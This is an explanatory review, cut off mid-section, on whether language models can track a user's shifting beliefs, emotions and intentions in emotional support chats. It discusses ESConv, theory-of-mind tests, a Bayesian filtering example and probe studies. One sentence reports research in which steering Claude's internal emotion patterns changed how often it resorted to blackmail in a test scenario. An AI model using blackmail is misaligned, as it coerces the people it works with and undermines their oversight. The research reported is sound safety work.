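# Whether language models can follow a user's changing mental state in emotional support conversations, and why it matters for helpfulness

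## Emotional support conversations and theory of mind

An emotional support conversation is meant to ease a person's distress and help them cope with its cause. People have these conversations with friends, relatives and volunteers on peer-support services, and many now also have them with chatbots built on large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to answer users. Researchers call the person in distress the user or the "seeker", and whoever replies, human or model, the supporter.

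About one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five. About half of all adults use chatbots, so roughly a fifth of chatbot users use them for emotional support or advice. Searching for information is much more common, at 42% of adults, while 4% use chatbots for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

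Figures of this kind vary widely with the question asked and the population surveyed. A May 2026 Elon University survey, published as the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a category that included entertainment and roleplay. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 24,000 students in England in which 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of those who did also sought help elsewhere.

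Emotional support overlaps with therapy but is not the same. In *SocialSim*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) list therapy and counselling among the settings for emotional support conversations, along with peer-support programmes and online services. Unlike a friend, a therapist offers an assessment, a method of treatment, usually a series of sessions, and professional responsibility for the result. Crisis intervention is for someone who may be in immediate danger, for instance from suicide, and its first task is to keep that person safe. Researchers tend to separate these kinds of help when they choose their data. Chen and colleagues, for example, excluded scenarios about suicide and professional medical treatment before building their set of support dialogues. But a real user who starts out wanting emotional support can come to need therapy or crisis intervention partway through a conversation,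 and may not say so.

### The ESConv dataset

Much of the research on emotional support by language models goes back to ESConv, a set of written conversations between pairs of crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), one acting as the seeker and the other as the supporter. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) collected it for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* because earlier work had narrower aims. Some systems produced replies that expressed a given emotion, while others recognised a feeling and responded with empathy. Liu and colleagues argued that a supporter needs empathy but also has to find out what the problem is and help the person deal with it.

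In the task they defined, the user arrives with an underlying problem and a negative emotion, whose intensity is rated from 1 to 5. The supporter knows none of this at the outset. The conversation is effective if the intensity is lower at the end. They listed several sub-problems a system would have to solve, including the need to "model and track the user's emotion state dynamically", both to choose what to do next and to measure whether the support is working. The field's goals therefore included tracking the user's emotion from the start, but not other parts of the user's mental state.

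Liu and colleagues adapted the stages of an ESConv conversation from the psychologist Clara Hill's model of helping skills. Hill's three stages are exploration, in which the helper finds out about the problem; insight, in which the person comes to understand themselves better; and action, in which the person decides what to do. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because insight usually requires the helper to reinterpret someone's feelings and behaviour, which they considered difficult and risky for people without experience. For the same reason, they left out what Hill calls challenging, or pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person does not see or does not want to change. Both are ordinary parts of a therapist's work, so these omissions mark fairly precisely where ESConv stops short of therapy. Supporters could depart from the order of the stages,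 which is a guideline.

Within the stages, supporters had to pick one of eight strategies before writing each message, so the labels record what the supporter meant to do.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem or the feelings around it | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account into other words | 5.9% |
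| Reflection of feelings | Names what the seeker seems to feel | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Tells of a similar experience | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Encourages the seeker | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes something to try | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers relevant facts | 6.1% |
| Others | Greets, thanks and so on | 18.1% |

Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Before each chat, the seeker named a problem (most often ongoing depression, a job crisis or a breakup), chose an emotion, rated its intensity and described the situation. About three quarters of the conversations were about a current situation, and the rest were about an earlier time in the seeker's life. Chats averaged 22.6 minutes and about 30 messages. After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker rated their helpfulness out of five, and the average rating rose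 from 4.03 in the first part of the conversation to 4.44 in the last.

The best-known numbers from ESConv are the seekers' distress ratings, which averaged 4.04 before the conversation and 2.14 after it. But Liu and colleagues kept only 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations they collected, and one criterion was that the seeker's rating had dropped by at least a point. They also rechecked 130 conversations that met the other criteria but showed no such drop, concluded that most of these seekers had read the scale backwards, and revised 92% of the 130. The revisions may well have been correct, but both steps make the average drop larger. Choosing conversations after which people mostly reported feeling better suited the goal of collecting training data. However, without a comparison group, such as seekers who wrote about their problem but sent it to nobody, ESConv cannot show how much of the improvement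 came from the supporter.

It also contains little about what went on in the seeker's mind. It records the seeker's emotion and its intensity at the start, the intensity at the end, and only ratings of the supporter in between. Readers have to work out from the text what the seeker believed or wanted at any point, and when that changed. Two people can both go from an intensity of 4 to 2 by very different routes, one gradually and the other after several relapses. To study these routes, *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had to add its own labels, using a language model to assign an emotion to each message. The seekers' messages were quite mixed, with 17% neutral, about 10% expressing gratitude, 8% hope, and 7% each stress and disappointment.

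Liu and colleagues trained models on the data. Their main model, a small version of the chatbot BlenderBot, learned to choose a strategy and then write a message to fit it. People who chatted with this model and with a version without this training preferred the trained one in 73 of 100 comparisons and the other in 20. A second comparison, more relevant to tracking, used a model that picked strategies at random but in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. It asked about as many questions and gave about as much advice, but at arbitrary moments. People preferred the model that had learned to choose its strategies by 56 to 36. This is modest evidence that timing matters. The overall preference was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the advantages in identifying the problem and giving suggestions were significant only at the 10% level, and the advantage in comforting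 was not significant at either level.

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After ChatGPT*, reviewed 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024 and describe a move from specialised models of this sort to general-purpose chat models. ESConv is still used, in a larger version with 1,300 conversations. But crowdworkers are expensive and the range of topics is small, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 3,229 new dialogues. Human raters scored a sample of these at 2.79 out of 3 for helpfulness, against 2.16 for ESConv. Such scores may not show whether a dialogue realistically captures how one person affects another. Gong and colleagues did not examine that dataset, but in the synthetic ones they compared, the simulated person often ended up in a plausible state while responding less realistically, from one message to the next, to what the counsellor had just written.

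### Mental states and theory of mind

A mental state is what a person believes, feels, wants or intends at a given moment, including what each of these is about. Suppose a user writes that their manager has called them to a meeting on Friday. They believe they are about to lose their job, they are afraid of the meeting, they want to stay at the company, and they intend to call in sick. The reply should depend on what the fear is about, because a user who dreads the meeting itself may want to rehearse it, while one who is worried about paying the rent may not.

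Now suppose the user remembers, ten minutes later, that the whole team got the same invitation. The belief weakens, the fear eases and the user may drop the plan to call in sick, but the wish to keep the job doesn't change. The parts of a mental state depend on one another but do not all change together. In *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume a simple order of influence, in which beliefs affect emotions, beliefs and emotions affect intentions, and all three lead to actions. In this example, a distress rating would drop by a point or so without recording the reason, which a supporter could build on.

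People can't observe each other's beliefs or wishes directly, so they infer them from words, behaviour and what they know of the situation. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others and reason with them theory of mind. The classic test for it in children is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the test, a boy puts his chocolate in one cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. The child being tested must say where the boy will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the first cupboard, because the boy thinks the chocolate is still there. Younger children tend to name the second. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, say theory of mind develops between the ages of four and six.

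The test works because the boy is wrong about where the chocolate is, so a child cannot answer correctly just by knowing its real location. The same situation is common in support conversations. A user who is sure that all their friends despise them may be wrong, but a supporter who goes only by the likely facts will reply as if the user did not hold that belief.

When language models began to pass false-belief tests, researchers disagreed about what the results meant, a dispute that Keller and Eisenmann review. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 did as well as people. Critics replied that the tasks came from published studies, which were probably in the model's training data, so it might have memorized the answers. Michal Kosinski tried to rule this out with forty new tasks, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis, and found that GPT-4 performed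 about as well as six-year-olds.

Tomer Ullman raised a different objection by altering a well-known task in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed the original task but failed altered versions like this one, which suggested that it had learned the usual shape of the story. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors on Ullman's tasks disappeared when the text spelled out what the change implied, for example that one can see into a transparent bag. The models may have failed more because they missed such facts than because they misunderstood belief.

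These models are all old, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones, but the problem with the test itself remains. The narrator of a false-belief story supplies every relevant fact and then asks one clear question about a third person. In a support conversation, the supporter has only the other person's account, which leaves things out, and is never asked to state what that person believes. Stating it correctly would also show only recognition, not application, which means using that knowledge to choose a reply.

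### How a chat model can keep track of anything

A human supporter carries an impression of the other person from one remark to the next. Earlier language software did something loosely similar. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, recurrent neural networks processed a text word by word and kept a running summary, which lost detail over long stretches. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, processes its whole input together instead of keeping such a summary.

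In a chat, the software gives the model the conversation so far each time the user sends a message, and the model works out its reply from that text. The models that Liu and colleagues trained in 2021 also took the dialogue history as input. They used the small version of BlenderBot because the larger versions could take in only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). An average ESConv conversation has around 530 words, so the larger versions would have lost more than three quarters of it.

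Many chat products also have a stored memory, which saves notes about the user and adds some of them to the model's input in later conversations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can include an explicit estimate of the user's state in those steps. Any tracking of the user's state has to come from the conversation, the saved notes, and the model's intermediate steps.

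So the model usually still has the user's earlier statements, and the difficulty is recognizing when they are out of date. In the example of the Friday meeting, "I'm about to lose my job" stays in the conversation after the user has stopped believing it, and nothing marks it as out of date. The model has to work out that the later message about the team's invitation changes how to read it. Stored notes make this harder, because a note saved that evening, such as "user is afraid of being fired", may turn up in a conversation a month later without the message that corrected it.

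Whether language models can follow a user's changing mental state and whether doing so helps the user are separate questions, but researchers often treat them as one. A model might follow every change and still reply badly, or follow none and still make the user feel better. Xiao and colleagues treated the questions as one in 2025 when they introduced DynToM, a set of test questions about fictional characters whose mental states change. They wrote that language models should be able to reason about "the shift of user mental states in support conversations to better help ...". They offered this as an example of why such a test is worth having and did not argue for it further.

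## What it means to model a changing mental state

A supporter tracks a user's mental state by estimating it and revising the estimate as the conversation continues. The estimate must remain tentative because the supporter has only the user's words as evidence.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) gives a similar definition for machines. An observer learns a model of a particular person, uses it to infer what Cuzzolin calls insights, such as the person's current emotional state or most likely next decision, and updates it as evidence comes in. For example, the observer might improve its model by learning over several weeks that a user dislikes advice. Within a single conversation, a supporter also has to get the user's current state right, such as by noticing that the same user wants advice tonight.

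### Sentiment, memory and warmth

Simpler abilities, such as sentiment labelling, can be mistaken for tracking a changing mental state. Sentiment labelling assigns an emotion, or just "positive" or "negative", to a piece of text, and it can work fairly well without any notion of a person. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used short stories written by a language model that was instructed never to name the character's emotion. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each story, which are fixed lists of numbers recording what other words each word tends to appear with. From these averages, a simple classifier picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Averaging discards word order, so "I was afraid and now I'm calm" gives the same result as "I was calm and now I'm afraid". A method can therefore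 label emotions fairly well without being able to tell which way someone has changed.

Tracking a user's mental state is also different from remembering facts. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) separates semantic memory, which holds concrete content for use in a reply, from the user state, a current condition that may shape what people write without their ever stating it. A model can remember the manager's name and the date of the meeting and still console someone who has stopped worrying. But tracking does require memory of the user's earlier state, since a model can't recognize a change without it. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tests models on what a speaker believed before an update, what they believed after it, and whether an update took place. It traces models' trouble with belief changes to how they represent and retrieve information over time.

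A model's warmth is probably the easiest thing to mistake for understanding. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found patterns of internal activity associated with particular emotions and measured them on eight messages from very different users. One had just lost a job of fifteen years, one was bored by a sales report and one had learned that honey never spoils. The "loving" pattern rose substantially just before the reply to all eight. Kindness is a good default for a support model, but kindness that is the same for everyone doesn't show that the model has understood a particular user. The user may still feel understood, so that feeling is weak evidence that the model is following their mental state.

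### Four demands

The ability breaks down into four demands, roughly in order of difficulty. In the Friday example, where the user remembers that the whole team got the same invitation, a model would have to:

1. name the current state (the user now doubts that they will lose their job)
2. notice that it changed (ten minutes ago they were sure of it)
3. say why (the invitation went to everyone)
4. use the result (stop preparing the user for a dismissal, and perhaps ask whether they still mean to call in sick).

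Xiao and colleagues wrote test questions about fictional characters. About 28% ask for a character's belief, emotion, intention or action in a single scene. The others ask whether a state changed between one scene and the next, why it changed, or how it developed over all five scenes. For example, one asks why John went from feeling inferior to feeling respected, and the correct answer is that Beverly praised his expertise. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes a specialised system that answered 96% of 1,420 of the test questions correctly.

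A model can notice a change by naming the user's state twice and comparing the answers, but an error in either answer can make the comparison wrong. If the model names each state correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right only 81% of the time. Explaining the change matters because a supporter who knows the reason for it can see what could undo it. For example, a user who relaxed because the whole team got the invitation will be afraid again on hearing that the company is closing the department, but a user who relaxed because a friend offered them a job may not be.

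Naming, noticing and explaining are forms of recognition, and using what was recognized is application. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp et al., 2026) calls these literal and functional theory of mind and tests them separately on human conversations, some of them from ESConv. In the recognition task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the correct description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the application task, it gets only the descriptions and picks the continuation that fits them from four options. The task leaves out the conversation because a model could otherwise choose whichever continuation stayed on topic, without using the mental state. This isolates application better, but it also makes the task less like a support conversation, in which the supporter can look back at what the user wrote. Most of the models tested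 did far better at recognition than at application.

Application covers both predicting what a person will do and choosing what to say to them. A supporter might correctly predict that a user will log off if offered a breathing exercise, but not know what to offer instead. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the choice into two steps. The model infers a hidden mental state from the dialogue, then produces a reply that depends on it. The paper also contrasts an observer, who reads about people in a story, with a participant, whose replies influence the other person's state.

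A model can also meet the fourth demand without meeting the others. "What would help most right now?" is a reasonable reply to almost anyone, so a single good reply does not show that the model recognised anything about the user's mental state.

### D'Andrade's ordering

Xiao and colleagues assumed that beliefs influence emotions, which influence intentions, which influence actions, an order they took from the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade. They used it to keep their characters' mental states coherent from scene to scene. A supporter can use it to predict what else a change is likely to affect, and to notice when the expected effect is missing. If the user in the Friday example accepts that the meeting is routine but is still just as afraid, some other belief is probably contributing to the fear, and the supporter can ask about it.

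D'Andrade's *A folk model of the mind* (1987) describes how ordinary Americans think the mind works, which may not be how it actually works. He sketched a model from the work of philosophers of language, then refined it by asking five high school and college students a long list of questions based on the sketch. He thought the resulting model was quite stable, because it also fits how Jane Austen's characters talk about minds in *Emma*. He noted that academic psychology relies less on conscious processes than the folk model does.

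Xiao and colleagues' version of the ordering doesn't include desires as a separate step, although what a user wants from the conversation may be the most useful thing for a supporter to know. The ordering also leaves out influence in the reverse direction, as when someone who is already frightened reads a neutral email from their manager as a threat.

Not all cultures divide the mind this way. D'Andrade himself found that people on Ifaluk, an atoll in the western Pacific, draw a less sharp line between thought and emotion. Lillard (1997), in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, describes the Ilongot of the Philippines, whose nearest word to "mind", *rinawa*, covers thought and feeling but also health, fertility and social relations. A model that always infers a belief behind every feeling may therefore misread some users, so the ordering is better used as a source of guesses than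 as a rule.

D'Andrade also suggested that people learn a model of private experience from public speech, in which wishes correspond to requests, beliefs to declarations, and intentions to promises and threats. This account suits a supporter who has only text. But people also declare things they do not believe, so a supporter has to treat a user's words as evidence of a mental state and decide how strong that evidence is.

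### Tracking as a Bayesian filter

A Bayesian filter is a standard method for using imperfect readings to estimate something hidden that changes over time, such as a ship's position. According to Cuzzolin, Bayesian methods are also the mainstream way to handle uncertainty in theory of mind. For a conversation, the filter needs what *Know You Before You Speak* calls a transition model and an observation model. The transition model gives the chance that a user moves from one state to another after a given reply. The observation model gives the chance that a user in a given state would write a given message.

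After each exchange, the supporter predicts the user's new state from the old estimate and the last reply, then reweights that prediction by how likely the user's new words are under each state:

new estimate of a state ∝ P(message | state) × Σ [P(state | earlier state, reply) × old estimate of earlier state]

The sum runs over every possible earlier state, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

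In an invented example, a user wants either to be heard or to have a plan, and the supporter puts the chances at 0.8 and 0.2. The supporter sends a validating reply, telling the user that their feelings make sense. Suppose that after such a reply, 40% of people who wanted to be heard now want a plan, and 10% of those who wanted a plan now want to be heard. The predicted chance that the user wants a plan is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. Next the user writes, "So what do I even say to him on Friday?" If someone who wants a plan is three times as likely to write this as someone who wants to be heard, the chance that the user wants a plan rises to 0.75.

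| | Wants to be heard | Wants a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Prediction after the validating reply | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of writing the new message | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| New estimate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New estimate if the model ignores change | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A model that ignores change applies the same evidence to the old estimate, gets 0.43 for a plan and keeps consoling. It reads the new message correctly but wrongly treats everything the user has written as evidence about one fixed state.

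Another message like the last would bring this model's estimate to 0.69, so here the stale reading delays it by one turn. The delay grows as the conversation gets longer. If the user had first sent four messages that each favoured being heard by three to one, the model would need six messages pointing the other way before its estimate favoured a plan. The filter would need only one, because with these rates, after every validating reply, it predicts at least a 40% chance that the user wants a plan.

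A supporter in a real conversation would not know these rates, but the conclusion hardly depends on the 40% figure. With the other figures unchanged, a plan is the better choice as long as the reply changes the state of more than about 9% of the people who wanted to be heard. The supporter needs only a rough estimate of how often people change, as long as it allows for some change.

The opposite error is to discard earlier evidence too quickly. A model that uses only the latest message would also reach 0.75 here, because the prediction happened to be split evenly between the two states. But if the user then writes "yeah, maybe", which fits both states equally well, that model drops back to 0.5, while the filter still has a prediction based on the earlier messages.

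Language models do not normally do this arithmetic, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a looser version in *ToM-agent*. Their model holds several guesses about the other speaker, with a confidence for each, and revises them by comparing the reply it predicted with the one it got. The filter is more useful as a standard for judging a supporter, though it can only weigh the states on its list. If the user wants to be left alone and that state is not listed, the filter will divide its confidence between two wrong answers.

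### Hard cases

Suppose a user writes "I'm fine, thanks" because they want the conversation to end. A sentiment labeller would record an improvement, but people write this both when they feel better and when they have given up on the conversation. If the message is equally likely in both cases, it is no evidence about the user's distress, and the model's estimate of that distress should stay roughly where it was after the earlier messages. The user's intention has changed, though, because they now want to leave.

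*LifeSide* (2026), a test of AI companions, builds this gap into its simulated users. Each has a hidden thought and a separate visible message, which may mask the thought or disclose only part of it. The software also records how much the user is willing to share. An observation model for real users would also have to account for what they hold back. The estimate should include trust as well, because a user who has stopped trusting the supporter will probably say less.

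The filter also needs to represent mixed feelings. Suppose a user has just moved her father into a care home and feels both relieved and guilty. An estimate of 0.5 for relief and 0.5 for guilt would be wrong, because it means that the supporter does not know which of the two she feels. The filter instead needs four states: relief alone, guilt alone, both, and neither. In the folk model that D'Andrade described, emotions can blend but thoughts do not, so it may be easier to start from her beliefs. She thinks that she will finally get some sleep and that she has broken a promise. If she then remembers that her father agreed to the move, the guilt may lift while the relief stays, a change that a single label such as "sad" could not record.

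The most serious case is a user becoming calm after making a dangerous decision. A user who has been in distress for weeks might write that they feel peaceful because they have made up their mind. They may have decided to leave a bad job, which is good news, or to end their life, which is an emergency. A model could correctly name the calm and notice the change in both cases, but it can distinguish them only if it knows the reason for the change. This case also does not follow D'Andrade's ordering, since an intention has changed an emotion.

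In the closest experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. They varied only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Later in the model's processing, a pattern associated with terror was more active for the dangerous dose, although the user's words were just as cheerful. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, separate from the emotion the user expresses. A supporter needs to assess both the situation and the user's emotion, because this user has not noticed the danger, and even a perfect estimate of their mental state would not include it.

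### Behaviour or internal representation?

A model that replied well in all these cases might not need to represent the user's mental state. Philosophers ask a similar question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) distinguishes the ability to predict and explain behaviour from the theory of behaviour, represented in the brain, that many think underlies it.

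Behaviour is enough to judge whether users get suitable replies. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach to agents that serve the same user over time. It treats an agent's choices as evidence of what its model of the user contains, without assuming anything about the form that model takes. A test of tracking could similarly alter one message so that the user's state changes, keep the rest of the conversation fixed, and check whether the reply changes to suit. The best reason to examine a model's internals is that no set of tests covers every case, and a model that passes by relying on familiar patterns may fail when a user does something unusual.

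To test whether a language model models its user, researchers usually train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, now an old model, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes reached accuracies of 0.94–0.98, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the model represents its user internally. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the classification on the same conversations without a language model, using only patterns of words and letters, and got 0.91–0.98 from the user's messages alone. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with each attribute, and had put cues to the attributes into the wording. The probes' high accuracies therefore don't show whether Llama models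 its users.

Barenholtz's averaged word vectors raise the same doubt about probes for emotion. Barenholtz did not test probes for belief, such as the ones Zhu and colleagues published in 2024 for characters in stories, but those probes need the same check. The objection applies much less to the Tylenol experiment, because only a number changed. Barenholtz says that experiments of that kind, and ones that alter a model's activations, are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

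If a model represents the user's emotions, it may not do so continuously. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, and these were much the same whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or two unnamed people. The patterns mostly followed the emotion relevant to the current phrase. The researchers also trained a probe to find a speaker's emotion at every point in a dialogue. On their own test dialogues, it was 76% accurate across fifteen emotions, even where the speaker was hiding the emotion. But they did not trust the probe, because the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

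They also found that when a text mentioned a person again, the pattern for that person's emotion reappeared. Because a transformer has access to the whole conversation, it might maintain an estimate of the user's mental state by reconstructing it when needed. An outdated estimate could then come from drawing on the wrong passage.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that a user's initial emotion stayed detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of tokens into the reply. However, a reply to a grieving user is likely to contain words about grief, and a probe could be detecting those words. The user also writes nothing new during those tokens, so the result cannot show whether the model would revise its estimate. If the initial emotion were still dominant after the user's feelings had changed, the model's estimate would be out of date.

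Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a representation and observing how the model's behavior changes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their emotion patterns and changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, but that result concerns the model's own conduct and provides little evidence of how it reads a user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) is more relevant. It extracts a model's representation of its user in a form that researchers can read, edit and put back. Editing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused a harmful request, although the request stayed the same.

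So at least one part of a model's representation of its user can affect what the model does. But the intent behind a harmful request is very different from the wish to be heard, and because the researchers changed the representation themselves, the result doesn't show whether the model would have revised it without their intervention. A comparable experiment for emotional support would switch the representation from wanting to be heard to wanting a plan, midway through a conversation, and check whether the model stopped consoling the user and started helping with the plan.

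## The argument that helpful support requires tracking

Xiao and colleagues took it for granted that a model which follows a user's changing mental state will help that user more. The claim needs an argument, and a reasonable one has five steps:

1. What helps a distressed person depends on their present mental state.
2. That state changes during the conversation, partly because of the support.
3. People often do not announce the change.
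4. A supporter who misses the change helps less.
5. So a helpful model must track the user's mental state.

Psychologists and communication researchers studied the first four claims in human helpers long before chatbots could hold such conversations. Much of their evidence concerns changes from one weekly therapy session to the next, but a chatbot has to deal with changes from one message to the next.

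### Matching the support to the person

*Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support* (Goldsmith, 2004) reports that studies of what friends and family do for someone under stress have seldom found consistent evidence that this support protects them. One explanation is that early studies treated the bereaved, the ill and the unemployed as similarly stressed, and added up every kind of help they received. If advice helps some people and annoys others, its average effect can be near zero.

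In their 1990 optimal matching theory, Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed that the kind of support should fit the kind of stress. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults* explains that *action-facilitating* support, such as advice or practical help, can remove the cause of the stress, while *nurturant* support, such as sympathy, helps people cope with it. Someone who could still save their job may need advice, while someone whose mother has died may need comfort. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) cite several studies that found the effects the theory predicts and several that did not.

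Even if the theory's predictions were always correct, they would not show that a supporter has to track anything. The theory classifies a stressful event by how bad it is, whether the person can control it, how long its consequences last and which part of life it affects. These rarely change within half an hour, so a supporter could ask about them at the start, choose a kind of support and never revise the choice.

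In other theories, a person's needs change as they work through an event. The psychologist Bernard Rimé has proposed that people need comfort during the emotional upheaval, then help making sense of what happened, and then new experiences. Batenburg and Das tested a version of this idea with 115 people, mostly students. Half wrote for fifteen minutes about their deepest emotions during a stressful event, and the others wrote about its consequences, its challenges and how they had coped. Each then received a comforting message, a message about learning from the experience, or no message. The researchers had written the messages in advance but presented them as coming from another participant.

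Batenburg and Das found that the message about learning from the experience reduced distress in people who had written about their emotions, while the comforting message worked no better than sending no message. They had expected comfort to work best for this group. Neither message made a difference for people who had written about consequences and coping. The groups had only about 19 people each, and a single note from a stranger is a weak form of support.

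The effect of a message did depend on the person's state, as the argument requires, but tracking is useful only if the best message also differs from one state to another. In this experiment, a supporter who sent everyone the message about learning would have done as well as one who chose a message for each person.

In other cases the best reply clearly differs, as with the user whose sudden calm may follow a decision to leave a job or to end their life. The first claim is therefore true of some changes, but research on matching doesn't show how common such changes are in ordinary conversations.

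### Comfort as a change of belief

In 1998 Goldsmith and Brant Burleson explained comforting as reappraisal. Burleson had said in Purdue News' *Conversation an active element in comforting* (1997) that people become upset when they believe events conflict with their goals or well-being, and recover by coming to see their circumstances more positively or realistically. A supporter's words help when they lead the person to reflect and reappraise. If this is right, successful support changes the user's beliefs, so the supporter's earlier estimate of those beliefs goes out of date.

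Jones and Wirtz tested the account in *How does the comforting process work?* (2006). They had 258 people talk about an upsetting event with an assistant trained to show low, moderate or high levels of nonverbal warmth and *person-centredness*. Person-centredness is the degree to which a supporter acknowledges someone's feelings, explores them and treats them as legitimate. People with a more person-centred listener put more of their thoughts and feelings into words, which made reappraisal easier, and those who reappraised the event felt better. The listener's behaviour also improved people's feelings directly, so reappraisal explained only part of the effect.

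Participants filled in the questionnaires after the conversation, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone who already feels better may look at the same event more kindly. *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (2021) provides better evidence on timing, because its 281 participants rated their distress after each of four messages from a computerized supporter. Distress was lower at the end whether the messages were high or low in person-centredness. It fell unevenly from one message to the next when they were highly person-centred, but changed little after the later messages when they were low in person-centredness.

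People's behaviour in these conversations changes too. In *The evolution of supportive conversations*, Rains, Ashtaputre and colleagues found in two datasets that the ways people sought or avoided support varied systematically as a discussion went on. The second claim is therefore well supported for distress and behaviour. But these studies did not measure what the person needed next, which can stay the same even when distress falls by a point.

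A supporter also cannot assume that a kind reply had the intended effect. *The Role of Supportive Messages, Appraisals, and Attributions in Facilitating Cognitive Reappraisal* (2025) reports an experiment with 304 adults who were facing ongoing bullying. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants came to see their situation more positively after messages low in person-centredness than after more person-centred ones. The difference arose from how lasting they thought the bullying was. Perhaps a message that takes someone's suffering seriously also suggests that its cause will last. The result strengthens the case for tracking, because supporters would have less need to check if kind replies always had the same effect.

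### What therapists miss

People seeking support only occasionally make their needs clear, for example by asking a question. *When support is needed*, a study of an online forum about alcohol use disorder, notes that helpers otherwise have to infer those needs from what people disclose.

Therapists should be good at tracking a client's state, since they have training and can see and hear the client. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) tested this, and *Presidential address* (Lambert, 2007), by one of the study's co-authors, describes the results in detail. After every session for three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, judged whether the client would end therapy worse off than they began it and whether they were worse off now. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate. They also knew that the researchers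 would measure this with the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), a form that clients complete in five to ten minutes about their symptoms, relationships, work and quality of life.

The therapists predicted deterioration for 3 of 550 clients and were right about one of them. Another 39 clients deteriorated without the therapists predicting it. A statistical formula that compared each client's scores with the usual course of recovery identified 77% of the clients who deteriorated, but also raised many false alarms. The formula had an advantage because the same questionnaire supplied its data and defined the outcome.

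This result is about forecasting, but the argument needs evidence about noticing. The therapists were better at noticing. They correctly identified 16 clients as worse off than at the start of therapy, but did not treat this as a warning about how therapy would end. The therapists therefore forecast badly partly because they did not use what they had noticed.

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do We Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined more directly whether therapists notice deterioration. At a university counselling centre, they identified 70 sessions where the client's OQ-45 score, taken before the session, was at least 14 points worse than at the first visit, a change too large to attribute to chance variation. The therapist's notes recorded deterioration for 15 of these sessions (21%) and improvement for two. For 41, the notes contained nothing about the client's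 progress.

A therapist with a full caseload may well forget how a client seemed two months ago, so Hatfield and colleagues also examined 41 cases in which the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session. The notes recorded the worsening in 13 cases (32%). In a separate survey, 32 of 36 therapists said worsening symptoms were one way they could tell that a client had deteriorated.

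Therapists do not write down everything they notice, so the true detection rates were probably higher. It is also impossible to tell from the notes whether a client kept quiet about feeling worse or mentioned it to a therapist who didn't record it. Unlike a therapist, a language model cannot hear a flat voice, but it can usually read the earlier messages instead of having to remember the last session among dozens of others. The third claim is plausible for models, but their error rates can't be estimated from those of therapists.

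The clients in these studies had reported the change on a questionnaire shortly before they met with the therapist.

### Telling therapists that a client is getting worse

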